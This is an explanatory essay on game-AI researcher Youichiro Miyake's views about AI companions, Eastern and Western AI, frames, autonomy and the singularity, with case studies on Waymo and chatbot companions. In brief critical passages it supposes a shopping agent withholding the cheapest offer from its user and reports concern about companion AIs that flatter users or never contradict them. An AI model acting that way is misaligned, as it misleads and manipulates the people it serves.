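# Youichiro Miyake's Public Views on AI, Society and Living with Artificial Agents

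## Who Miyake is and how game AI shapes his views

Youichiro Miyake (三宅陽一郎) is a Japanese developer and researcher of artificial intelligence for video games. He works at Square Enix, the company that makes the *Final Fantasy* series, and is a project professor at the University of Tokyo. In books, interviews and talks, he also discusses how people and AI should live together. He argues that artificial agents should be companions that remain separate beings, not extensions of their users. He uses "agent" to mean a program that senses, judges and acts by itself, for a single function.

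Miyake studied mathematics at Kyoto University, took a master's degree in physics at Osaka University and entered the doctoral programme in engineering at the University of Tokyo. He has worked on game AI since 2004, according to his profile at UTokyo-IIS, the university's Institute of Industrial Science. He joined Square Enix as lead AI researcher in April 2011 and became general manager of its AI division in January 2022. Rikkyo University made him a specially appointed professor in April 2020, and he received his doctorate in March 2021. In October 2022 he became a professor at the University of Tokyo, where his staff page lists his field as "AI Spatiology". He has written more than ten books, including a philosophical series called *Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence* and a co-authored volume on the AI of *Final Fantasy XV*, a 2016 role-playing game in which the player travels with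 three computer-controlled friends.

Miyake's game AI is the kind the games industry develops, software that perceives, decides and acts in real time inside a digital game. Many people instead associate the phrase with programs that beat champions at go. His slides *ゲームと人工知能* ("Games and AI", 2026) distinguish AI that plays a game from the outside, as in chess, shogi and go, from AI that makes up a game from the inside, as in Mario or Fortnite. He says universities study the first kind and the industry develops the second, because academics can rarely produce a whole game.

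### The three-part model

Early video games mostly used scripts to control characters, and the game system moved an enemy like any other object on the screen. In *Researching AI Technologies Created in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s*, a history based on interviews with developers and surviving design documents, Miyake contrasts this with the autonomous character, which has its own sensors, decision-making module and body. The pressure to change came from three-dimensional games. In the abstract for a February 2017 talk in Tokyo, included in Synced's report *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*, he argues that stages had become too complex for scripts.

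But autonomous characters can each make a sensible choice and still produce a bad game. For instance, every companion might rush to rescue the player at once, or they might have scattered when the story requires them to be together. Miyake's solution is to divide the work among three kinds of AI. He calls this the MCS-AI dynamic cooperative model, after the initials of its parts, and dates it to 2020. His slides of 20 May 2026, *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* ("Agent-Based Society"), include a diagram of it.

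The character AI controls a single character, recognising its surroundings, making its own decisions and moving its body. The spatial AI describes the space in a form the other two can use. It manages navigation data, searches for paths, analyses tactical positions and recognises objects. The meta AI sits above both. It monitors the whole stage, places characters in it and creates the flow of the game. It also gives orders to the character AI, which sends back reports and questions. Both query the spatial AI.

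This invented scene uses the mechanisms that Synced described for *Final Fantasy XV*. The player is walking through a wood with three companions when an enemy comes out of the trees.

1. One companion's sensors register the enemy. Its character AI now has new facts to work with: where the enemy is, where the player is, what condition its own body is in.
2. The character AI changes state from travelling to fighting. In *Final Fantasy XV* a "state machine" handled these broad changes, while a "behaviour tree", a branching set of possible actions, picked the particular move within each state. Here it picks an attack from the side.
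3. To attack from the side, the companion needs somewhere to stand. The character AI sends a query to the spatial AI, which generates candidate points around the enemy, filters out the bad ones (behind a rock, say) and returns the best point with a route to it.
4. The companion sets off. A steering system keeps it on course and around obstacles.
5. The meta AI has been monitoring the fight all along. The other two companions are already attacking the same enemy, so it sends the first one an order to stay back and guard the player.
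6. The character AI drops the attack, queries the spatial AI for a position near the player, moves there and reports back.

The order specified what the companion should do, and the character AI determined where to stand and how to get there. The point of the model is this division, in which a central program directs the characters without controlling their movements.

The third part has grown since the game came out. In 2017 Miyake still called it navigation AI, and it mainly found points and paths. The 2026 slides also link each part to newer technology, with language models for the character AI, generative AI for the meta AI and "spatial computing" for the spatial AI.

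The meta AI also controls pace. Synced gives an example with four states: build up, sustain the peak, let it fade, and relax. The program moves between them based on factors such as how many enemies the player has killed, where the player is and how much time has passed, and it adjusts the number of enemies to match. Miyake traces the idea back to *Pac-Man* (1980), whose ghosts attack in waves and then retreat to the corners of the maze, and calls it the first game to use a meta AI. That seems generous, since the waves followed a timing table and he reports in the same history that developers of the period did not intend to create AI at all. *Xevious* (1982), his next example, has a better claim because it responded to the player. It sent out flying enemies in order from weak to strong and moved back in that order whenever the player lost.

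The history is more convincing on motive. Toru Iwatani, who designed *Pac-Man*, told Miyake that game AI came out of "caring about the user's emotions". The game's ghosts surround the player but leave one escape route open, whereas a go program that deliberately left its opponent a way out would play badly. In games, an AI succeeds when the player has a good time, and two decades of working on that problem could easily lead someone to think of AI as company.

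Synced's reporter, an AI researcher, was surprised that such a sophisticated game ran on such simple rules, with little learning involved. A character in *Final Fantasy XV* is autonomous in the sense that it chooses among behaviours based on what it senses, but designers wrote those behaviours. Much of Miyake's practical experience of living with agents comes from agents of this kind.

### Why he chose games

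Miyake explained why he chose games in *How AI fulfills gamers' 'fantasy'*, a Rakuten Today interview tied to a technology conference run by the internet company Rakuten. He wanted to make "whole" AIs instead of developing algorithms, and to create artificial life, "something with a body and a mind" that acts in real time and reacts to its environment. Games seemed to him the best place to do this.

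The article is undated, apart from a remark that the conference took place "last month". It most likely dates from the second half of the 2010s, because it introduces Miyake as lead AI researcher, a post he took up in 2011, and lists the three parts as character, navigation and meta AI, terms he used in February 2017 and had replaced by 2020. According to the article, he finished a doctorate before he entered the industry in 2004, but his university profile dates the doctorate to 2021. The writer probably mistook the doctoral programme for the degree. This error matters little for Miyake's motives, which the article quotes directly, but it is a reason to check the article's background facts elsewhere.

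In the interview, Miyake compares his characters to self-driving cars because both must recognise a changing environment and decide in real time. The comparison leaves out a large difference in how they get information about their surroundings. Designers build the game world and give the spatial AI its terrain as prepared data, while a car must use its sensors to identify roads and people.

His example of a use outside games has the same gap. He imagines a hotel lobby where a meta AI observes the guests and sends robots to carry their luggage or lead them to their rooms. He argues that a single robot would struggle to understand what guests are thinking, while a program that observes everything at once could manage it more efficiently. That may be true, but a lobby can't provide data as complete as a game's record of every button the player presses.

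He also hoped eventually to make characters self-conscious and able to understand human players just by observing how they play. He tied the work to Descartes and to Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view), and concluded that "intelligence is life", though none of this is evidence that a game character has a mind. This background explains why his later arguments emphasize body and surroundings so much, where a critic of AI from another background might have started with language or logic.

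### Where he speaks in public

Miyake's views are spread over many kinds of publication, and they differ in how directly they give his own words.

His essays state his views most directly. He has published them in *Gendai Shiso*, *Eureka* and *Genron*, Japanese magazines of thought and criticism, and in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The publisher Seidosha collected them in a book in July 2024, but some of the opinions in it are older. He also wrote a short English article, *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, published in the UTokyo-IIS Bulletin. It proposes the three-part model as a design for running cities.

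Interviews show how Miyake expresses his views when pressed, but an editor has chosen the questions and often the theme. In December 2023, the official website of the *Ghost in the Shell* franchise announced the English version of an interview with him, *The Potential of Eastern AI*. The interview was part of a special feature, *The East*, edited by the critic Naoya Fujita, which presented the East as fresh territory for thinking about AI. The interviewer's introduction credits Miyake with the terms "Western AI" and "Eastern AI" and summarizes his main assertion "broadly". It also describes Western AI as a field heading for an inevitable impasse, but it doesn't attribute this forecast to anyone, so the statement is the interviewer's, though Miyake may well agree with it.

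Company dialogues need similar care. Linking Society, a website of the electronics group Hitachi, published a discussion between Miyake and Hitachi staff on whether AI will become more centralised or more distributed. The Hitachi participants were developing distributed AI, so Hitachi had an interest in the answer. The discussion describes Miyake as a Rikkyo professor, which places it after April 2020.

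Miyake has also been the interviewer, questioning Iwatani and other developers of the 1980s and 1990s for his history of game AI. Several of these interviews appeared between 2017 and 2019 in the AI society's journal and on a Japanese games website. They are good evidence of what he finds worth asking, but the answers reflect the developers' views rather than his own.

### The ministry presentation of May 2026

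Miyake gave the fullest recent outline of his ideas in a talk to a government study group. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs the group, which studies the relationship between people and digital technology, looking ahead to about 2050. According to its terms of reference (*開催要綱*), the group is meant to find ways for people to flourish alongside such technology, which can also sway human decisions and restrict freedom. Miyake is not on the March 2026 membership list (*構成員*), but he spoke as a guest at the third meeting, held online on 20 May 2026. His talk was titled "Agent-Based Society", by which he means a society in which people deal with computers, and often with one another, through agents instead of applications.

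His deck has 135 slides, and he cannot have explained them all. The meeting lasted two hours and twenty-five minutes and had five presentations, so an equal share of the time, including discussion, would have given him about thirteen seconds a slide. The diagram of the three-part model appears five times, and two slides still present a city simulation from a December 2021 conference paper as a future prospect. The deck looks like a collection of material from many talks. Miyake was willing to put his name to the statements in it in 2026, but he may not have said any particular one aloud that day.

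The ministry's summary of the proceedings (*議事要旨*, 2026) condenses what he said in his talk into four points and records his answers to two members. An official wrote it, and its wording can be milder than the slides. One slide states flatly that AI cannot solve even problems similar to the ones people give it. The summary states only that present AI solves problems within the frame, or problem setting, it receives. On 16 June the ministry's secretariat followed with a digest of the discussion (*事務局資料*, 2026), under a new headline about people and "city AI" cooperating through agents. The digest repeats the summary almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence of what he said.

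One of the two answers concerns how far a game developer's experience applies outside games. Junji Oyama, a member from a national research institute, asked how a game world differs from the digital spaces where people will lead part of their real lives. According to the summary, Miyake replied that the technology may be the same, but a game is separate from reality and organizes its problems around a story, roles and a worldview, while the real world is paired with its digital counterpart and each keeps extending the other. This is a considerable concession about how much of his game experience applies elsewhere. The meta AI in the wood could hold a companion back because designers had already decided what a good fight looks like, and nobody has made that kind of decision for a hotel lobby.

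## Artificial agents as companions, and the contrast of Eastern and Western AI

Miyake links his preference for AI as a companion to a claim about culture. In his book series *Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence*, he divides AI into "Western AI" and "Eastern AI". The introduction to *The Potential of Eastern AI*, his 2023 interview for Ghost in the Shell, summarizes the contrast in English, in the interviewer's words.

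On this account, Western AI is the typical AI of today. Its builders work from the top down, reducing intelligence to parts, concentrating on words and logic, and defining a system by its function. Eastern AI works from the bottom up, emphasizes bodies and relationships, and puts "existence" before function. For example, a Western designer of a robot guard dog would start with the job of guarding and add the sensors and rules it needs. An Eastern designer would start with a creature that has a body, lives in a particular yard and gets used to a particular family, and whose ability to guard might develop from there.

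### From monotheism to Japanese AI

The argument behind the labels has four steps:

1. Western philosophy, under the influence of monotheism, regards words and concepts as closely akin to god.
2. Eastern philosophy regards them as illusory and transient.
3. This difference affects how readily people accept AI and how they develop it.
4. Japanese culture, as part of the Eastern tradition, could therefore produce a counter to Western AI.

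The interviewer calls the third step Miyake's primary assertion. The fourth appears only as a question about the potential of Japanese culture, so it is closer to a hope than a conclusion.

Miyake's own slides, posted under his username (miyayou (2019), in *Mindfulness and AI*), show how the second step might matter to an engineer. They draw on Yogacara, a Buddhist school that holds that the world consists of consciousness, and reproduce a scheme of eight layers from the scholar Koitsu Yokoyama. The first five layers are the senses, which grasp their objects directly, without words. The sixth uses words to turn what the senses grasp into concepts. The seventh clings to the idea of a self, and the eighth, the storehouse consciousness, holds the seeds from which everything else grows. Because perception in this scheme comes before words and does not need them, an engineer who accepted it would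 be unlikely to start with words.

Miyake asks on one slide whether engineers could implement the way cognition rises out of the storehouse. On another, he reverses the Buddhist aim of freedom from worldly attachments and would rather give some to AI, presumably because a program without any has no stake in the world. This fits his wish to build whole artificial beings. He poses both ideas as questions, however, and doesn't give a method for creating attachments in a machine.

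Other material in the same deck conflicts with the first step, the claim that monotheism keeps Western thinkers attached to concepts. Alongside the Buddhist material, Miyake uses the medieval Sufi thinker Ibn Arabi, and he equates Ibn Arabi's "absolute one" with the Tao and with Buddhist emptiness. Ibn Arabi was a Muslim, and Islam is strictly monotheistic. The same list includes Roland Barthes, a twentieth-century French critic. If both belong on it, monotheism can't be what keeps Western thinkers attached to concepts. The claim may concern only mainstream European philosophy, with mystics and literary critics as exceptions, but religion then explains much less. Elsewhere in the deck, Miyake says that the East looks for truth in the world and the West looks for it in thought, which avoids the problem.

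The third step makes one claim about building AI and another about accepting it. On building, "Western AI" describes rule-based programs well but current language models badly. Language models are made of words, but nobody writes their rules from the top down. Developers train a network on a huge amount of text and find out afterwards what it can do. That makes the models Western in their material and rather Eastern in their construction, though they have no body. Miyake's 2019 deck separates symbolic AI from neural networks, and his example of a neural network is AlphaGo, a go program from a London company.

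One of Miyake's slides shows an "Eastern view of intelligence" that is horizontal, with gods, people, AI, deer and single-celled paramecia on one level. Next to them are the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, Sony's robot dog AIBO and the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet. The caption refers to the "eight million gods" of Japanese tradition, according to which a god dwells in everything. This picture could easily make an artificial friend seem less strange. But it comes from Shinto, while the argument about words comes from Buddhism, and neither depends on the other. People could treat AIBO as a neighbour without having any view on whether concepts are illusions.

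### How much "the East" explains

In *What Lies Between “Ghost in the Shell” and “Ghost in the Shell”*, Naoya Fujita (2023), who edited the series in which the interview appeared, applies the labels "Western" and "Eastern" only "tentatively". He describes the East as a region of many diverse cultures and notes that individuals differ too. He also draws the distinction differently. His "Western" view is the dream of leaving the body behind to live as pure consciousness, and his "Eastern" view is that a mortal body connects people to the world around them. His example of the Western view is the first *Ghost in the Shell* film, which is Japanese.

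Miyake's case mostly concerns Japan, and Japanese experts disagree with one another. He presented his agent-based society at a ministry meeting in May 2026 alongside four other speakers, and according to the official summary, some of the speakers held very different views. Hajime Asama, a roboticist at Waseda University, told a member that robots are only tools. Masahiko Inami of the University of Tokyo wanted technology to support people as "one body" with them, adjusting the amount of help as they wish. Hitachi's speakers expected people and AI to become partners who keep changing together, and suggested that AI for personal or creative uses might have some endearing gaps. Miyake expected future AI to form teams with people.

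All four positions came from one country on the same afternoon. Culture may still shift the average position, and Fujita reports that the American books on AI he read were more hopeful about life as information, while the Japanese ones assumed that life and body belong together. But engineers cannot choose between tools, fusion and partnership on the basis of a tradition that is compatible with all three.

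### Cooperation between separate beings

Miyake prefers AI as a separate partner to AI as an extension of oneself, and his reasons don't depend on Eastern thought. His May 2026 slides show a person who sets a large frame, or problem, and marks off smaller frames inside it as jobs for AI. He labels this "AI as an extension of oneself". On the next slide he repeats the diagram but rejects it as a picture of cooperation, writing that becoming one is not cooperation and that the point is to cooperate while remaining an other.

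This is hard to dispute as a point about words, since cooperation takes two parties and a surgeon does not cooperate with a scalpel. Near the end of the deck, Miyake turns to the important question of why anyone should want a second party when an extension would do. He starts by equating a person's intellectual level with intelligent action through interaction with the environment, so better surroundings can make a person more capable. He then adds an autonomous other to the diagram and writes that dealing with it generates feelings of trust and widens human intelligence. The following slides apply this to a city where people deal with agents and a meta AI.

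The slides do not explain how an "other" widens intelligence. Most likely, a separate being can notice that a person is working on the wrong problem, while an extension works only on the problem its user has set.

A navigation app is a good test because it is so useful. A driver enters an address, and the app finds a route. If the driver misses a turn, the app calculates a new route to the same address, but it never suggests that the trip is a bad idea. With practice, the driver hardly notices the app, much as a brush or sword in skilled hands seems to merge with its user. Tamura (2025), in *From Interiority to Interaction*, takes the example of the brush and sword from the anthropologist Fabio Gygi, who calls this merging "cathexis".

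By Miyake's standard, the app is an extension rather than a cooperating agent. Yet it lets someone new to the city drive across Osaka at night, which is a gain in intelligence by his own definition. Since extensions also widen intelligence, a separate agent has to add something more to justify being separate. Miyake doesn't reject extensions outright. The same deck lists "augmented humans" alongside autonomous AI as places where AI will enter society, with each side learning from the other.

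In a hypothetical game, a player orders a wounded companion to charge. The companion's character AI registers its low health, refuses the order and retreats behind a rock. The player then has to consider the companion's priorities as well as their own, and may realise that the charge was a poor plan. Because the companion can refuse, its help is meaningful when it does join an attack, and the player can come to trust it. A driver can rely on a navigation app, but this kind of trust doesn't arise because the driver has no reason to question the app's loyalty.

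The companion does better on this test, but its designers wrote the rule that made it retreat. The order to stay back might also have come from the meta AI, which manages the pace of the fight. A companion that looks to the player like an independent being with its own priorities may therefore be carrying out the studio's. This is harmless in a game, since the studio wants the player to enjoy the fight, but a shopping agent that declined to show its user the cheapest offer would be separate from the user in the same way.

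Miyake reserves "autonomy" for an AI that is aware of itself in the world and designs its own learning, and he states on a 2026 slide that autonomous AI does not exist but will advance dramatically in the 2030s. If the trusted other has to be autonomous in that sense, it does not exist yet by his account, and the wounded companion is at best practice for a relationship with such an other. The deck also twice illustrates the coming agent-based society with a drawing of one agent that "serves" its user in place of many applications. A servant can be a separate person and can refuse an order, so this does not flatly contradict the idea of a companion. But the agent in the drawing says it will generate whatever is needed, which makes it much closer to the navigation app than to the companion behind the rock.

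Eastern thought does not help Miyake much here, because his account of cooperation needs a boundary between oneself and the other person. The 2019 deck quotes Yokoyama on a Buddhist ideal of dissolving that boundary, in which one stops distinguishing between oneself, the other person and the act that passes between them, so that a giver no longer takes pride in having given. Jiro Kokuryo, head of a Japanese research programme on people and information technology, also starts from coexistence and cooperation but reaches the opposite conclusion from Miyake. He rejects the choice between leaving decisions to people and entrusting them to machines, and looks forward to a new subject in which people and machines have become one.

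Two beings who stay separate will never understand each other completely, though people often maintain friendships with only partial understanding. Miyake seems to accept this limit. In a 2018 lecture in Tokyo, he asked whether people and AI can understand each other, and devoted a chapter to whether understanding has to be total or can be partial.

### Persons by treatment

Anthropological work on robots in Japan offers a way to discuss artificial companions without relying on monotheism or on machines having minds. Tamura builds on Gygi's studies to argue that personhood arises in a relationship. Gygi, borrowing a phrase from the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David, writes that people personify things "as, when, and because" they socialise with them. They do not first decide that a robot is a person and then treat it as one. Gygi also distinguishes *inochi*, life, from *kokoro*, heart or mind.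 A robot may never count as alive, but it can acquire *kokoro* through repeated interaction with people.

In one of Gygi's cases, an AIBO at a community meeting walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and then went straight through it. Its owner rushed over to rescue it and blamed the damage on its mischievous personality, where a developer might have blamed the sensors. Tamura argues that the rescue mattered as much as the explanation, because without the rescue the people there would have seen a malfunction.

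For Gygi, a thing seems to have agency when it resists its user or fails to do what its designers intended. This supports Miyake's intuition that an other has to be able to say no, but it also means that a mere bug can make a thing seem to have agency. If a game companion disobeys the player by staying behind a rock, the player can't tell from one incident whether it is protecting itself or has a path-finding bug. The player would have to see it hold back when hurt and charge when healthy over many fights before having good reason to rely on its judgment.

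Miyake's slide describes *feelings* of trust, which chatbots can easily produce whether or not they deserve that trust. Tamura notes that chatbots win trust by using personal pronouns and affirmations, and that users can form one-sided attachments to them, as fans do to celebrities. The status of an artificial companion can also change with the setting, as when an AIBO is a pet in the living room and a machine at the repair shop.

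The relational account is therefore a better explanation of why people accept artificial companions than Miyake's argument about god and words. It is based on what owners do, such as repairing their robots and mourning them, and people outside Japan can do those things too. But it does not describe the being Miyake wants to build, one that exists in its own right before anybody finds a use for it.

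### A slime for a friend

Miyake's employer, Square Enix, is developing an artificial friend. In spring 2026 the company and Google announced Oshaberi Slimey, or "Chatty Slimey", a chatbot for the online role-playing game *Dragon Quest X* that runs on Gemini. According to AUTOMATON's *Dragon Quest creator wants AI game characters to feel like real "friends"* (2026), it will analyse a player's progress, screenshots and inventory, and advise on what to do next or which equipment to use. Players will also be able to talk to it aloud. When the article appeared in May, Square Enix had tested a beta version but had not set a launch date. The article presents the ideas of Yuji Horii, the creator of the series, and does not mention Miyake.

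Horii calls the AI "not just a convenient tool, but a friend to each individual player". He thinks people feel embarrassed about treating an ordinary AI as a friend and that a game character makes this easier. He likes the idea that Slimey can listen with empathy to players' worries, including those unrelated to the game. He hopes players might still consider such characters friends after they stop playing.

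Slimey matches only part of Miyake's description of a companion. It has a name, a place in a world and a role next to the player. But it also answers prompts, has information about what is in the player's bag and exists to help, so on the evidence so far it is a friendly-looking extension. Nothing in Horii's account suggests that it would tell a player something unwelcome. A companion designed to be good company has a function from the start, whether its designers are Eastern or Western.

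AI companions make it easier to confide, which is also what worries their critics. In *AI, Initially a Tool, is Evolving into a Partner*, Mitsui (2026) describes people in Japan taking to AI the troubles they find hard to raise with friends or parents. AI is available late at night and never gets tired. Mitsui also reports concern that users will depend on an AI that flatters them or agrees too much. In a December 2025 report, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute asks whether AI companions are a miracle cure for loneliness or a narcotic, and notes that they stay close to their users and never contradict them.

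Miyake's idea of cooperation offers a partial answer to concerns about flattery and dependence. By his standard, a companion that never contradicts its user fails because it is no longer an other. One that could disagree, or suggest that its user talk to a friend, would be closer to what he describes. Users might still become dependent on it, since people can get attached to difficult characters too. A company that earns money from conversations would also have little reason to build a companion that ends them.

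Miyake does not make this reply himself in the ministry's record. The official summary contains two questions to him, one about work and one about game worlds, neither about dependence. The closest exchange came earlier in the meeting, when a member named Kozuka asked other speakers what happens to human choice if AI can manipulate it. Inami answered that people should assume AI can steer their decisions, and proposed that they wear AI of their own to protect their judgment.

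## What AI can and cannot do, autonomy and the singularity

A companion that remains a separate being should be able to question the job it receives. Miyake says today's AI can't do this, and in his May 2026 slides he explains why with the idea of a frame. A frame is the setting of a problem, which determines what counts as relevant and as a solution. He writes that most AI cannot get outside the frame people give it, while people create frames and change them flexibly.

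Suppose a school wants fewer pupils to arrive late and uses a program to redraw the bus routes. The program tries thousands of routes and returns the best one. A teacher might instead ask why lessons have to start at eight. The program could not have suggested a later start, because it could change only the routes.

Miyake adds, without the earlier qualifier "most", that AI does not pose problems of its own, solves only the problems people give it, and cannot solve even similar ones. The last claim fits a go program, which is useless at chess, but it is wrong about a language model, which can solve one algebra problem and then ten more like it. Whether AI can leave a frame is harder to judge. A chatbot given the school's question in plain words may well suggest a later start, since nothing restricts it to buses. But somebody still had to notice the late pupils and ask the chatbot, so the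 claim that AI poses no problems of its own is the one most worth testing.

He also says that people have experience that AI lacks. The teacher, for example, presumably questions the timetable because of their experience of standing at the school gate on a winter morning.

### Closed and open problems

Miyake calls a problem closed if nothing unforeseen can happen in it, and open if it can. He also separates specialised situations, which someone has defined completely, from general ones. His examples of specialised situations are precision assembly and route search. Together the two distinctions make a grid:

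| | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Image diagnosis, shogi, go, document formatting | No example |
| **Open** | No example | Movement, driving, bodily skill, new art |

Miyake writes that AI already surpasses people on closed problems and in specialised situations but basically cannot handle open or general ones. He associates the AI end of the grid with precision and the human end with intuition.

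In slides from July 2026, Miyake describes board games as easy for a program to reason about because time is divided into turns and space into squares, though finding the best move may take a long search. In most digital games, time and space are continuous. A character has about a sixtieth of a second to decide, and its move only has to be good enough.

Image diagnosis is an awkward example of a closed problem because a scan can show something nobody was looking for. The task is closed only if someone has decided in advance which diseases count. Miyake seems to accept this later in the sequence, where he relabels the two regions as problems with a closed frame and problems without one. The new labels are better because they make closedness depend on how people set up a problem.

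The empty corners are a bigger difficulty. An exam with questions from every university subject is closed but general, and language models do well on such exams. Driving a taxi looks specialised because it is a single job, but it takes place on an open street. If AI can succeed in either corner, then "closed" and "specialised" are separate conditions, and AI may not need both.

### Ability, agency and autonomy

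In the same deck, Miyake divides intelligence into three elements. Intellectual ability is a collection of functions such as inference, learning, thinking and decision-making. Agency (*shutaisei*) means entering deeply into the world, establishing oneself there as the starting point of action, and acting. Autonomy (*jiritsusei*) combines self-awareness with self-designed learning, and he says no AI yet has this combination.

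A go program has great ability but no agency, because it only returns moves. A game companion that retreats when wounded has some agency, because it has a body and acts from its own position in the world. But it has no autonomy, because it does not choose what it learns.

Miyake uses the three elements to arrange the history of computing in layers:

| Layer | From | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1940s | |
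| Applications | 1960s | The flexibility of software |
| Intelligent applications | 2010s | Intellectual functions |
| AI agents | 2020s | Agency |
| Autonomous AI | 2030s | Autonomy |

His dates are rough. On the next slide he writes that intelligent applications have existed since the 1970s and advanced rapidly in the 2020s, and that agents have existed since the 1990s and are advancing rapidly from 2025. By May 2026 the claim about agents mostly described what was already happening, so his main forecast is the leap in autonomous AI that he expects in the 2030s. He gives no argument for that decade. The closest he comes to explaining how the leap would happen is the idea that developers will integrate many agents into one being.

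This forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI never poses problems. An AI that was autonomous in Miyake's sense would design its own learning, so it would have to decide what to learn next, which is already a way of posing a problem. The simplest solution is to read the claim as a description of present AI. The ministry's summary of his talk words it that way, and the word "most" in his first version supports the same reading. But then the claim doesn't mark a permanent boundary between people and machines, and by his own timetable it will hold for only a few more years.

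Another solution is to let an autonomous AI pose smaller problems within a purpose that people have chosen. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, takes a similar view in an article for the ministry's policy journal. He writes that autonomous general-purpose AI must have a purpose to act on and must judge what a situation requires without detailed instructions, but he doesn't require it to invent the purpose.

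Miyake's July slides include a 2019 experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes, ramps and boards. The agents gradually learned to use these objects and discovered six tactics, one after another. Each new tactic gave the other side a problem that no programmer had specified, although the researchers had chosen the game, the objects and the reward.

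If that counts as designing one's own learning, part of autonomy arrived years before Miyake's forecast. He probably has more in mind, since his definition also requires self-awareness. No agreed test for machine self-awareness exists, so people may still disagree in 2040 about whether his forecast came true.

### The singularity as a change of relation

The singularity usually means the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. Miyake defines it as a shift to a new stage in the relationship between people and AI. He thinks AI already surpasses people on closed problems, so in his view it overtakes them one task at a time and has been doing so for years.

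His diagram has two lines of development. On the human side, AI extends people's intelligence and five senses, producing augmented humans. On the machine side, agents combine into autonomous AI. The two learn from each other in a place where they interact, and crossing the "singularity line" replaces their present relation with a higher one. The July deck suggests that a game might be such a place. He writes there that people and AI generally can't understand each other, partly because each has a different world, but that they can come to understand each other through a game.

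Go is a good example of people and machines learning from each other. According to Miyake's July slides, AlphaGo had one network that learned from professionals' moves and another that improved through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. After AlphaGo beat the best players, professionals began to learn from go programs by studying their moves.

However, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games. Mutual learning requires people to have something to teach, and the strongest programs no longer need human teaching, though professionals still learn from them.

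The usual singularity, in which machines overtake people at everything, reappears in Miyake's grid. He marks the problems that AI will eventually cover and those that people are good at, and on the next slide he adds the words "complete singularity". He doesn't define the phrase, but it most likely means that AI's region has expanded to cover the human one. If so, the new relation could be only a stage on the way to the usual singularity.

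Miyake could answer that augmented humans will be more capable than people are now. That answer would work only if the person still contributed something to the combination of human and AI. He also doesn't say how anyone could recognise the new stage. His definition would not settle whether it began when chatbots spread or is still decades away. The definition is more useful as advice about what to pay attention to than as a prediction.

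### The slides of 2019 and 2026

Miyake's August 2019 slides on explaining AI to secondary-school pupils, which predate ChatGPT by three years, already contain the grid, the "complete singularity" and the diagram of frames. They describe AI as a specialised intelligence that can do only one thing, though often better than people. AlphaGo can only play go, a navigation system can only find routes, and a cleaning robot can only clean.

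The July 2026 deck repeats the claim that an AI does only one thing, with the same examples. The deck is a sample curriculum and Miyake reuses slides freely, but by then the claim was no longer true as a general description of AI. The same deck includes a shooting-game companion that players talk to aloud and game characters that speak with the help of GPT-3, an early language model. A language model does only one thing if producing text counts as one thing, but that standard is too broad because it would also cover the work of novelists and lawyers.

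Some of Miyake's newer material is better. The 2019 slides have no forecast for the 2030s. In May 2026 he puts OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini under "language reasoning" and a question mark under "spatial reasoning". He uses "spatial reasoning" to mean recognising a space by imagining one's body in it, as animals do, and using this to guide action. A lack of spatial reasoning is a more plausible limit for a language model than being able to do only one thing.

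Miyake's view of the singularity has changed more than his view of AI's limits. In 2019 he contrasted a human "fused" with AI and an autonomous AI, which he called AI's "pure crystal", and his diagram mainly showed where the technology would accumulate. The 2026 version adds the present and higher relations between the two sides, and the place where they meet. This fits his preference for cooperation between separate beings better than fusion did.

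### Driving

Miyake includes driving among the open problems that he says AI basically cannot cope with, so driverless cars are a direct test of his claim. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in overall crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher on a small sample.

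The company's own figure is almost the same, at 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions in the same article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may not reflect how today's cars perform. Even so, a claim that AI basically cannot drive is no longer tenable.

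The failures support a narrower version of it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

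Drivers normally assume that a freeway lane is for driving in. When cones and a patrol car close a lane for the night, a human driver usually grasps that the task has changed from getting past to staying out, which is roughly what Miyake means by changing a frame. A car that drove into the closed lane might have failed to make this change, but it might also have failed to detect the cones, which would be a fault in perception.

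The case for a frame problem is stronger because Waymo's cars have failed in several situations that look quite different but all suspend the ordinary rules of the road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

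Engineers have a similar idea. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 of a standard automation scale, which IIHS explains as driving without human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5, driving under all conditions, does not exist yet. Reimer refuses to call Waymo's driving autonomous because staff can help the cars remotely when they run into trouble. So AI can handle many unforeseen situations within a frame that people set and maintain. This may be enough for passengers, since most crashes happen on ordinary roads for ordinary reasons.

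### The Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical conjecture is about as closed as a problem can be. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, had remained unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a check of all 175,187 files found no errors and that a second, independently written program confirmed the result.

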